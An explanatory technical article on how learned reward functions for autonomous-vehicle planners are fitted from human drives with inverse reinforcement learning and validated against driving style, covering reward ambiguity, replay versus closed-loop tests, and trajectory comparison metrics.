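# Validating learned reward functions for autonomous driving against observed driving style

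## What does it mean to validate a reward function learned from driving?

In an automated car, the planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Many planners generate a large number of possible trajectories (paths over time), score each one, and select the one with the highest score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. Engineers in motion planning and control usually reverse the sign and call it a cost function, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as equivalent. An engineer can tune the reward function by hand, or a computer can learn it from recordings of people driving. Validating a learned reward function means checking that the car drives as intended when it follows that function, which takes more than one kind of test.

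### One planning cycle

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner built by researchers at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Each planning cycle starts from the car's present state. The planner samples accelerations and wheel angles that the vehicle can physically carry out, and uses a model of the surroundings to predict where each would take the car. It then samples again from each of those places, and repeats this until it reaches the end of its time horizon. To keep the number of branches manageable, it drops redundant ones with a low value, but it preserves different manoeuvres, such as staying in lane, changing lane, swerving and stopping hard. Each cycle produced about 4,000 trajectories on average. The paper calls them "policies", a word that elsewhere in the field means a rule for choosing actions.

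For every trajectory the planner computes features, which are measured quantities such as jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), the gap between actual and target speed, or the distance from the lane centre. This planner has twelve. Each feature has a weight, the number that says how much it counts. The value of a trajectory is then

V = −(θ₁F₁ + θ₂F₂ + … + θ₁₂F₁₂)

where F is the total of a feature along the trajectory, with later moments discounted, and θ is its weight. The minus sign turns the features into penalties, so a larger weight makes the car avoid more of that feature.

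The planner drives the highest-value trajectory that satisfies its fixed constraints, so Rosbach and colleagues hold that the reward shapes the driving style without compromising safety. That is true only to the extent that the constraints exclude unsafe trajectories. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Karlsruhe that combines two existing planners and rejects any proposal that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. It scores the remaining proposals with preset weights (2 for comfort, 5 for progress, 7 for time to collision) and brakes hard if none remain. On nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives, each of the two existing planners alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the shared check reduced the number to 16. This kind of filter also accepts a trajectory that follows the car ahead far too closely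 but has no predicted crash, so only the reward can penalize that trajectory.

### What a weight does

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow truck and the left lane is free. The planner compares three candidates on only two features, speed error and lateral acceleration, and speed error has a weight of 1. The feature values below are invented, but the planner uses the same arithmetic.

| Candidate | Speed error | Lateral acceleration | Value if lateral weight is 0.25 | Value if it is 1 | Value if it is 3 |
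|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk overtake | 0.1 | 0.4 | **−0.20** | −0.50 | −1.30 |
| Gentle overtake | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 | **−0.40** | −0.80 |
| Stay behind the truck | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | **−0.60** |

When the weight on lateral acceleration is below 0.5, the car overtakes the truck briskly. Between 0.5 and 2 it overtakes gently, and above 2 it stays behind the truck. Changing the weight within the middle range makes no difference in this scene, though it might change how the car drives on the next bend. If another car is alongside on the left, the constraints rule out both overtakes and the weight has no effect.

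The table also shows why driving style, the way a driver habitually drives, includes both the manoeuvres the driver chooses and the speeds, gaps and smoothness with which the driver carries them out. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) use the established terms "tactical behaviour" for which manoeuvre a driver makes and "operational behaviour" for how the driver makes it. Going from the brisk to the gentle overtake is an operational change, while going from the gentle overtake to staying behind is a tactical one. Siebinga and colleagues recommend that validators check tactical behaviour first, because a single measure of distance can miss a gross error. For example, a model that hits a car in the next lane may have strayed only a little sideways from the path the human drove, and so score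 well on average distance.

### Why learn the weights at all

Twelve weights that interact in this way are hard to set by hand. Rosbach and colleagues call the work tedious, and it grows with the number of roads, because one set of weights does not suit them all. In a follow-up, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, give the example of the lane centre: keeping to it matters on a straight road, while in curves the car should have room to deviate. Nor is there much guidance on the right balance between, say, comfort and progress, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. (Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.)

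Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the hand tuning by inferring the weights from recorded human drives, called demonstrations, on the assumption that the driver was roughly maximising some reward. It still needs an engineer, who in the Volkswagen work chose the features and set the discount on later rewards. It also needs a lot of computing and varied recordings.

In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of methods that refine a driving model after its first training, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that developers still usually tune by hand the weights that combine several rewards. They warn that a combined score can rise because the car exploits one easy component, while the driving as a whole gets no better. Researchers are also working on learned costs, though not always through pure imitation. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains its cost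 on collisions and off-road violations as well as on expert driving.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a learned reward "works" may be making any of three claims, and they can easily offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The most modest claim is that the reward fits the recorded drives. At each moment of a recording, the planner has a set of candidate paths, and a reward that fits gives high values to those near the path the human took. The natural test uses recordings kept out of training. One common measure is the expected distance, which is the average distance of the candidates from the human drive, weighted by the probability the reward gives each one. Another is the expected value difference, which is the gap between the average value of the candidates and the value of the human drive. Both measures average over thousands of candidates,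 but the car drives only one of them.

A further claim is that the reward produces the intended driving when a planner maximises it. Maximising is a harsher test than fitting, because the search will find any trajectory that the reward overrates. Knox and colleagues make the general point that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. Suppose the drivers in the recordings all overtook the truck, and the lane behind them was always empty. A reward with no feature for traffic coming up from behind could fit those drives very well. A planner that maximises it may then pull out in front of a fast car, unless a constraint stops it. To test this claim, someone has to define the intended driving beforehand, whether that of the average human driver, a calm one or a particular customer, and then run the planner and look at how it drives.

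The third claim is that this driving is acceptable on the road. If the recorded drivers all followed trucks too closely, a reward that reproduces the habit passes on the first two counts, assuming the engineers meant to copy those drivers, but it still should not be used on a motorway. Knox and colleagues argue that a driving reward ought to conform to the interests of everyone with a stake in it, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, regulators and nearby residents, and that the weight of these interests differs between regions. They found no research on how to measure that conformity. Similarity to recorded driving cannot establish it, so the evidence has to come from the judgement of the people affected, traffic law, and data on crashes and near misses.

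A planner can also do well in simulated driving while matching recorded drives poorly. PDM-Closed, one of the two planners inside Mosaic, has no learned reward. It generates just 15 candidates, from five target speeds and three lateral positions, and scores them by written rules. According to Le Large and colleagues, it had the best nuPlan scores of its time in simulated driving but did very poorly in nuPlan's comparison with recorded drives. In simulations where the surrounding traffic repeats the recording, PDM-Closed scores 92.8 and the human drive scores 93.5. Two different ways of driving can satisfy the same criteria about equally well, so a poor fit to the recordings doesn't prove that a planner drives badly.

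### Two baselines

A distance from the human path means little without something to compare it with. The expert-tuned baseline, a reward whose weights an engineer set by hand, provides that comparison. In *Driving with Style*, a motion-planning expert tuned one reward for general driving, and the learned rewards had to come closer to the human drives than that reward did. Beating this baseline shows that learning can replace manual tuning, though the strength of this evidence depends on how good the expert was and how much time they had.

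The situation-informed baseline is a reward fitted separately to each kind of road situation, with the kind known in advance. *Driving Style Encoder* uses three drives recorded around the Hamburg trade fair grounds and divides the route into four situations: sharp curves, stops with turns at traffic lights, stops at lights without a turn, and lane following. It fits a separate linear reward to each. A car on the road isn't given these labels, so the baseline serves as a reference for judging methods that must infer the situation. Those methods can still outperform it, because a reward fitted to one narrow kind of situation can overfit and the baseline's result depends on how the situations were divided.

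### Replay and closed-loop tests

Both Volkswagen studies used recorded data for replay tests, in which the simulation, after every planning cycle, put the car back on the path the human had driven. Such tests need few resources, are repeatable, and give the planner exactly the same scene as the human each time. In a closed-loop test, the results of the car's earlier decisions instead carry over into later planning cycles.

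The difference is large for small, steady errors. If a planner steers 5 cm too far left in every cycle, a replay test records a 5 cm error each time. In a closed loop, if nothing corrects the car, the error reaches a metre after twenty cycles. The replay test also interrupts manoeuvres. If the human stayed behind the truck and the planner starts to pull out, the test sets the car back behind the truck at every cycle, so nobody learns whether the overtake would have gone well. The Volkswagen recordings could not have shown this scene anyway, because both studies concentrated on static surroundings and switched off the prediction of other road users' behaviour.

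Replay is one form of what the field calls open-loop testing, in which the planner's output has no effect on what it sees next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree:

- Open-loop tests score the car only in situations that the expert reached.
- They often penalise a valid alternative to what the human did.
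- They typically contain no reaction from other road users.
- Closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator that never appear in a recording.

*LaWanle* (2026) notes that the two kinds of test rank planners differently on nuPlan, and that on nuScenes, another widely used dataset, distance errors favour a model that merely extrapolates the car's present motion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work at Waymo in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures within one family of models, though not across different designs. Replay might therefore be fairer for comparing two sets of reward weights in the same planner than for comparing two planners. This is a guess, because Waymo varied the amount of data and computing, not the reward.

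Closed-loop tests have their own weakness, because the other drivers must be simulated. In the results of Le Large and colleagues, the recorded human drive's score falls from 93.5 to 80.3 when the surrounding cars react to it by a simple rule instead of repeating what they did in the recording. The human's path is the same in both tests, so the drop comes from the change in traffic.

### Is there an accepted procedure?

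In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues searched the literature on driving rewards for a comprehensive validation framework and found none, apart from a list of eight checks by Knox and colleagues that a person works through by hand. They doubted that this would scale. One check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which they considered impractical to verify manually for a task as complex as driving. They called for an automatic framework and suggested that software that generates critical traffic scenarios could be a first step.

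No such framework seems to have appeared since, but parts of one have. Gu (2024) responds directly to the review's complaint in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. He writes the reward as a small state machine and uses a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a formal model, to look for violations before training starts. For example, it can check that rewards for comfort and progress never offset the penalty in an unsafe state. This guarantees the property for the model, but Gu demonstrated it only on a single left turn at an intersection, and it does not measure similarity to human driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The measure is for reinforcement learning in general, and its result is only as reliable as the person's stated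 preferences.

Other work tests driving scores against human judgement, which comes closer to the question of acceptability. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected cases where people disagree with a rule-based score, including scenes in which the score penalizes a human driver for slow progress although caution was justified. *DriveJudge* (2026) used part of that collection to test whether a score rates the preferred trajectory higher in each of 862 pairs. The test leaves out pairs in which neither trajectory was clearly preferred. *DriveReward* (2026) trains driving models on a learned reward and then measures how they drive, including in closed loop. Adding the learned scores to a rule-based reward made the models safer and slightly less efficient.

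## How is a driving reward learned from human drives, and what does the data leave open?

The planner in *Driving with Style* (Rosbach and colleagues) gets its reward weights from maximum entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed this method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model taxi drivers' routes through Pittsburgh. It finds the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. Often many different sets of weights explain the drives about equally well, and some would make the car behave differently in situations that the recordings don't contain.

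### From recorded drives to weights

The method assumes that a human driver usually picks a trajectory with a high value but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of a trajectory falls exponentially as its value falls:

p(trajectory) = exp(V) / Z = exp(−θ·F) / Z

θ·F is the weighted sum of features, θ₁F₁ + θ₂F₂ and so on. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−θ·F) over every trajectory the car could have driven, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same θ·F are equally probable, and a trajectory whose θ·F is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times less probable.

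The exponential follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions have the same average features as the recorded drives. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some trajectories without any basis in the features. They also assign probability to whole trajectories instead of to the choices at each junction. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin on the same road, a model that divides the probability junction by junction gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third.

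To learn the weights, the computer maximises the logarithm of the probability of the human drive:

L(θ) = −θ·F(human) − ln Z

The slope of this function with respect to one weight has a simple form. The first term contributes minus the human's feature. The second contributes the average of that feature over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

∂L/∂θᵢ = (expected Fᵢ) − (demonstrated Fᵢ)

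If the model's trajectories have more jerk on average than the human drive, the slope is positive, and the computer raises the weight on jerk. It repeats this for all the weights until the averages match. (In the 2008 paper features add to the reward instead of reducing it, so the difference has the opposite sign.)

If the model's average features match the human's, and the driver's real reward is a weighted sum of those features, then the model's drives score as high on that reward on average as the human's, even if the learned weights are wrong. This guarantee applies to a model that samples trajectories from the learned probabilities. It does not cover the Volkswagen planner, which always takes the best trajectory its constraints allow, so its average features may not match the human's.

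The method worked fairly well on taxi routes. Ziebart and colleagues had over 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 drivers and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

### One drive past a truck

Another example with a slow truck uses two new features, time lost and closeness to other vehicles. The numbers are invented. The car can stay behind the truck (A), change lanes early (B), or drive up close and change lanes late (C). The human driver chooses B. Learning starts with both weights at 1.

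| Option | Time lost | Closeness | θ·F | exp(−θ·F) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.21 |
| B: change early | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.58 |
| C: change late | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.21 |

The expected time lost is 3 × 0.21 + 1 × 0.58, or about 1.21, and the expected closeness is the same. The human drive has 1 for each, so the gradient is (0.21, 0.21), and the computer raises both weights. If it adds the whole gradient, the probability of B rises from 0.58 to 0.63.

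Ziebart and colleagues could calculate the sum recursively because the Pittsburgh road network, with over 300,000 road segments, was finite. They also saved time by considering only reasonably good routes. A car can vary its acceleration and steering continuously, so nobody can sum over every possible trajectory. Rosbach and colleagues instead use the roughly 4,000 candidates from each planning cycle to calculate both Z and the expected features. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also replaces the full sum with one over a limited number of feasible trajectories.

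The human's exact path is not among the candidates, so Rosbach and colleagues measure each candidate's distance from it in position and heading and treat the nearest as the demonstration. They can also accept several close candidates as demonstrations. If the nearest is too far from the human's path, they leave that planning cycle out of training. They store every candidate's features, so training only has to recalculate the probabilities when the weights change.

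The choice of candidates affects the result. If the planner never generated option A, then with both weights at 1, the probability of B would be 0.73 and the gradient would be (−0.27, 0.54). The computer would lower the weight on lost time, because the only alternative to the human's choice was faster. If the planner instead generated two near-identical copies of A, the gradient would be (0.52, 0), because the sum counts A twice. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) builds its sampler from vehicle kinematics and adds a re-sampling step based on the distance between trajectories, though the paper acknowledges that this distance may not be the best choice. On recorded traffic, its method came closer to the human drives than three other IRL methods did.

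Training with the Volkswagen planner is also circular, because the planner uses the current reward to decide which branches to drop. When training began from the expert-tuned reward, the candidates used as demonstrations were on average 7% closer to the human's path than when it began from random weights. Rosbach and colleagues suggest regenerating the candidates as the reward improves, which they expect to speed up learning.

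### What the drive leaves open

Option B beats A if the weight on closeness is less than twice the weight on lost time, and it beats C if the weight on closeness is more than half the weight on lost time. So the human's choice, B, is the best option for any ratio of the two weights between 1/2 and 2.

The data also don't determine the size of the weights. Equal weights of 1 give B a probability of 0.58, weights of 2 give 0.79, and weights of 5 give 0.99. Whenever the human's choice is strictly the best candidate, scaling up all the weights makes it more probable, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum. The planner changes lane early in all three cases, but larger weights reduce the expected distance from the human drive because that measure uses the probabilities. A reward can therefore score better on expected distance without changing how the car drives.

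Now suppose the car comes to a van parked on a narrow street. It can wait for a wider gap, with features (2, 0), or squeeze past at once, with features (0, 1.5). The penalty is 2θ₁ for waiting and 1.5θ₂ for squeezing past, so the car waits if θ₂/θ₁ is above 4/3 and squeezes past if it is below. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, 1.5) both explain the drive past the truck, but the car squeezes past the van under the first and waits under the second.

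More drives help if the driver is not perfectly consistent. If the driver changed early in eight of ten such encounters, stayed behind once and changed late once, the likelihood has a maximum at weights of about 2.08 each. If the driver changed early twelve times in twenty, stayed behind seven times and changed late once, the best weights are about 1.19 and 1.84. Their ratio is 1.55, and the car would wait behind the van. In this model the frequency of the driver's lapses determines the ratio, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption about lapses. If the driver stayed behind seven times because the left lane was icy, and no feature measures ice, the learned weights would wrongly reflect a dislike of closeness.

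Even then, the data cannot show whether a driver has strong preferences or just drives with little random variation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, notes that a rescaled reward can explain the same behaviour if the assumed noise is rescaled with it. The overall scale does not affect the planner's choice, because the planner picks the option with the highest value.

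A common way to stop the weights from growing is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares, as *Driving Behavior Modeling* does to prevent overfitting. The penalty gives a single set of weights, but those weights depend partly on the units of the features. In the example with one drive past the truck, a penalty of 1.1 times the sum of squares gives equal weights. If an engineer records closeness in units half as large, its values double, and the same penalty gives a ratio of about 1.5 when converted back to the old units, which changes whether the car waits behind the van. Rosbach and colleagues normalise the maps from which their planner reads features of the surroundings. This makes the scales comparable, but the normalisation is still a choice.

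### How far the ambiguity goes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards under which an observed behaviour is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every IRL method. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from worse ones. In the truck example, this rule gives equal weights if neither weight may exceed 1, but nothing in the drive shows that the driver has those preferences.

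One kind of ambiguity, reward shaping, survives even unlimited data. Ng and two co-authors described it in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward of each step from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from one for the starting state and one for the final state. All trajectories from the same start share the first of these, and over an endless horizon the second fades away, so the ranking does not change. For example, a reward might give the car 1 point for entering the left lane and take 1 point away when it leaves. Without discounting, a complete overtake gains nothing.

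Two rewards that are equivalent over a whole trip might still lead a real planner to drive differently if it looks only a few seconds ahead. It may count the point for entering the left lane but not the return, which lies beyond its horizon, and so overtake too readily. For tasks of fixed length, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the potential to be zero after the last step, which rules out such leftover reward.

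Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* how much unlimited data of each kind can reveal about a reward. If the driver always acts optimally, the data can't distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. If the driver makes lapses of the exponential kind, and their overall rate is known, only two kinds of change to the reward go undetected in situations the driver could have reached. One is shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average the same, for example between skidding and not skidding after braking on a wet road. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving a similar result in 2002, that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in models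 of repeated choice.

These results allow the reward to take any form. A planner with twelve fixed features, each with one weight, has much less freedom, because few potentials can be written as a weighted sum of those features, though some can. For example, a feature that adds up signed acceleration measures only the difference between final and initial speed. If all the candidates end at the same speed, no demonstration can reveal its weight.

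Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every compatible reward leads to the same result in the intended use. That is largely the case when the car drives in the environment where the human drove, but compatible rewards can lead to very different results when the environment responds differently to the same action. They prove that a reward can then fit the original environment perfectly and still take any average value wherever the responses differ. The proof requires a reward that depends on the outcome of an action. The Volkswagen reward depends only on the state and the action, so the proof does not apply to it, but the problem of the parked van remains.

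### Averaging over the rewards that fit

If the data cannot single out one reward, a planner can consider all the compatible rewards, for example by guarding against the worst case. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) optimise performance under the least favourable reward in the set, and give an algorithm for deciding which of two behaviours is preferable. In the parked van example, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, waiting could score up to 0.83 below the better choice, and squeezing past up to 0.33 below it. A worst-case rule that compares these losses therefore favours squeezing past. Such a rule limits the loss from misjudging the driver's preferences, but not necessarily the risk of a crash.

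In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that worst-case rules can be too conservative, while picking an arbitrary compatible reward often generalises poorly. They instead minimise the average loss over the compatible rewards. Because the value of a behaviour is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

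The average depends on how the weights are expressed. In the truck example, the compatible ratios run from 1/2 to 2, and their midpoint is 1.25. If the weights are instead scaled to add up to 1, the share of closeness runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and its midpoint gives a ratio of 1. Both averages make the car squeeze past the van, but they would lead to different choices in a scene with a tipping point of 1.1. Lazzati and Metelli found a similar problem in a popular method that counts all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, which makes some behaviours more likely than others before any data is used. They replace that range with one that gives every behaviour they consider the same share.

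With this choice, the centroid has a simple form. For an expert who always acts optimally, it gives 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. For a maximum entropy expert, it is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. Recordings alone are enough to estimate either. The authors prove that planning with the exact centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the expert's true reward, provided the model of the expert's behaviour is correct.

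In a new environment, there is no such guarantee for the particular expert. The centroid only gives the lowest average loss over the chosen set of rewards, and the equal shares may no longer hold there. The paper's simulations use 10-by-10 grids, and the second environment reverses the direction of every arrow. The resulting behaviour is mostly an attempt to repeat the expert's actions in each cell, which would be of little use at a parked van that the human never encountered. For a state without data, the version for optimal experts gives every action the same reward. Averaging over weights, as in the truck example, carries over to new scenes only because the features link one scene to another.

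### Choosing more informative drives

Observing the driver at the parked van would narrow the range of ratios, because either choice there rules out the ratios on one side of 4/3. Observing the same choice at the same truck again would not narrow it. A scene with a tipping point of 1 splits the range of shares in half. If the driver never lapses, five scenes that each halve the remaining range reduce it to 1/32 of its original width.

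*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, so it recommends using a diverse set of environments. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect that combining data sources will narrow the range of possible rewards when each source leaves different ambiguities. Another possible source is asking people which of two drives they prefer.

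*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the environment in which an expert gives the next demonstration, for example by changing the road conditions in a driving simulator. The method first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. It then calculates how much the expert's best behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed, and requests a demonstration where that behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations of weights that are still most uncertain.

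After the first phase, in every available environment, the loss from planning with the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error may remain, and more demonstrations cannot remove it if no available environment reveals some combination of weights that matters there.

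The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the states and actions are finite, and that the expert follows the exponential model with a known amount of noise. An extension covers experts who deviate from the model, but with an error proportional to how far from optimal they are. A human driver with unknown habits, recorded on a continuous road, meets none of these conditions exactly. The method also can't detect a missing feature.

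In tests with 100 randomly generated mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100. The proof does not cover this variant, which omits the first phase. The two-phase version needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it, and the researchers had to guess the length of its first phase because they could not calculate the length the theory requires. Active selection had no advantage when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward.

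Engineers can't choose the traffic on a public road, but they can partly choose the scene in a simulator or on a test track. They could also search existing recordings for moments when the compatible rewards give the highest score to different trajectories. Human driving at those moments narrows the range of possible weights most. The same search could help with validation, because it doesn't matter which compatible reward the computer learned in scenes where they all give the highest score to the same trajectory.

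## How is driving style compared with a human drive?

Researchers compare the planner's driving with the human's by measuring how far apart their trajectories are, whether the car makes the same manoeuvre, how much room it leaves and how smoothly it moves. These measures can give conflicting results, and one can improve while the human's choice becomes less likely under the model. Comparing reward weights reveals little about style because different weights can produce the same driving.

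### Distance from the human path

A common measure is the average displacement error, the distance between the planned position and the human's position at each time step, averaged over all T steps:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖planned position − human position‖

Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that also covers heading:

d = ∫ αₜ ‖human state − planned state‖ dt

The difference between the states combines the distance along the road, the distance across it and the squared difference in heading. The factor αₜ gives later moments less weight. That makes sense for a planner that replans soon, since the car never drives the far end of most plans. But by this measure, a plan to change lane at the end of the horizon is almost the same as a plan to stay in lane.

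Distance also doesn't account for what lies beside the path. Suppose the human passes a parked car at 50 km/h with 40 cm to spare. One candidate follows the same path, except that for one second of a five-second plan it runs 50 cm closer and hits the car, which gives it an average error of 10 cm. Another candidate follows the human's path safely but drives 5% slower. Because it falls steadily behind, its average error is 1.7 m, 17 times that of the candidate that crashes.

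One remedy is to tolerate more error along the road than across it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes, allows 4 m along the road and 1 m across it after three seconds at normal speeds. This tolerance accepts the slower car but also the 50 cm error, so only a separate collision check can distinguish the two candidates.

### Averages over all the candidates

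With p for the probability the reward gives a candidate, d for its distance from the human drive and V for its value, the formulas for expected distance and expected value difference are:

expected distance = Σ p·d

expected value difference = Σ p·V − V(human)

In the truck example, the car could stay behind (A), change lanes early (B) or change late (C), and the human chose B. Let A, B and C lie at distances 2, 0 and 1 from the human path. The table shows the value difference, without its minus sign, as the weights on lost time and closeness change in size but stay equal to each other.

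| Both weights | Probability of B | Expected distance | Expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Halving the weights from 1 to 0.5 lowers the expected value difference from 0.42 to 0.27, even though the expected distance rises from 0.64 to 0.82 and the human's choice becomes less likely. The expected value difference falls because it is measured with the reward being tested, so smaller weights shrink every gap in value. A reward of zero for everything would bring the difference to zero, which is a perfect score on this measure.

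These figures use the unweighted value of a single demonstration, whereas the formula in *Driving with Style* multiplies each demonstration's value by its probability. With the probability included, halving the weights still shrinks the difference from 1.27 to 0.82.

An expected value difference therefore cannot rank two rewards on its own. Scoring both sets of candidates with one fixed reward puts them on the same scale. Rosbach and colleagues did this in part of their evaluation, using the expert-tuned reward, but the resulting scores reflect the expert's preferences rather than the driver's.

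As the earlier example showed, expected distance can improve without any change in the driving, so it helps to also report the distance of the trajectory the planner selects. Expected distance has the same faults as distance itself. Here C counts as closer to the human drive than A, although in C the car drives right up to the truck before pulling out.

### Manoeuvre, safety margin and comfort

To catch gross errors, Siebinga and colleagues first sort every drive into one manoeuvre, using simple rules such as whether the car moved into another lane. The simplest measure is then the share of scenes in which the planner and the human make the same one:

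match rate = scenes with the same manoeuvre / all scenes

They set aside behaviour that no human showed, such as a collision, and compare speeds and gaps only within each remaining manoeuvre.

Common manoeuvres can dominate the match rate. Even in the difficult scenes that Xu and colleagues collected, lane changes make up only 10.3%. A planner that never changed lane could still match the human in almost 90% of the scenes, so it is better to report a separate rate for each manoeuvre. The rate also depends on how the rules classify borderline cases, such as a recording that ends halfway through a lane change.

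Within a manoeuvre, the safety margin is often the most telling part of a driver's style. Two measures describe the margin to the vehicle ahead:

time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

time gap = gap / own speed

Time gap and time to collision detect different dangers. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 15 m behind a truck moving at the same speed, has a time gap of only half a second, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the truck is 60 m ahead and moving at 10 m/s, the time gap is a comfortable two seconds, but the car will hit the truck in three seconds if neither changes speed. Neither measure covers traffic that crosses the car's path. For that, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists post-encroachment time, the time between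 one road user leaving a shared piece of road and the next one entering it.

Benchmarks often reduce these margins to pass or fail. *NAVSIM* (2024), which draws its scenes from the nuPlan recordings, gives a plan full marks for time to collision if the value stays above a threshold for four seconds, and none otherwise. This works as a safety check, but a driver who leaves twice the required margin gets the same mark as one who barely meets it. Comparing style requires the planner's and the human's actual margins in the same scene.

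Comfort measures use acceleration and jerk:

jerk = change in acceleration / time

Rahmani and colleagues report that, for measures such as jerk and lateral acceleration, researchers usually give the maximum or the share of time above a limit, such as 4 m/s³ for jerk or 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration. Using a limit hides differences between systems. For example, all eight driving systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* pass NAVSIM's comfort check at least 99.9% of the time.

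Smooth driving can also be bad driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tests planners on a harder version of the benchmark. A small network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command passes a stricter comfort check in 77.7% of the recorded scenes, compared with 36% for PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from Mosaic. But the network stays within the drivable area in only 55.7% of these scenes, and its overall score is 14.1, compared with 56.6 for PDM-Closed. Conversely, a sudden swerve is right if it avoids a falling scooter, as in one of the scenes from Xu and colleagues.

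### One drive is one sample

All these comparisons treat the recorded drive as the correct answer, although the same driver might have done something else a minute later. As a result, a planner can get a higher match rate by always making the driver's most common choice than by reproducing the driver's habits. The driver who changed lanes early in twelve of twenty encounters with a truck stayed behind in seven and changed late in one. A planner that chose at random with those same frequencies would match the recorded manoeuvre only 49% of the time (0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05²), while one that always changed early would match it 60% of the time.

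Xu and colleagues asked people to rate three different five-second trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10. Raters deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A planner that stays within a set tolerance of a rated trajectory gets that trajectory's rating, and its score drops tenfold for each additional tolerance it deviates. Among 19 systems submitted by research teams, the rating was only mildly correlated with average displacement error. One system had one of the smallest errors but was rated worse than most, and another was among the best rated despite a larger error than many.

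This method widens the set of acceptable drives to only three. A plan far from all three gets the minimum score of 4, whether it turns the wrong way at a junction or does something sensible that nobody rated.

Cao and colleagues instead leave a planner's rule violation out of their score if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This excuses a car that briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but they acknowledge that it might also hide real failures, because people don't always drive safely.

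Siebinga and colleagues prefer recordings of human driving from drones or roadside cameras, because drivers who know they are being recorded may change how they drive.

### Comparing whole distributions

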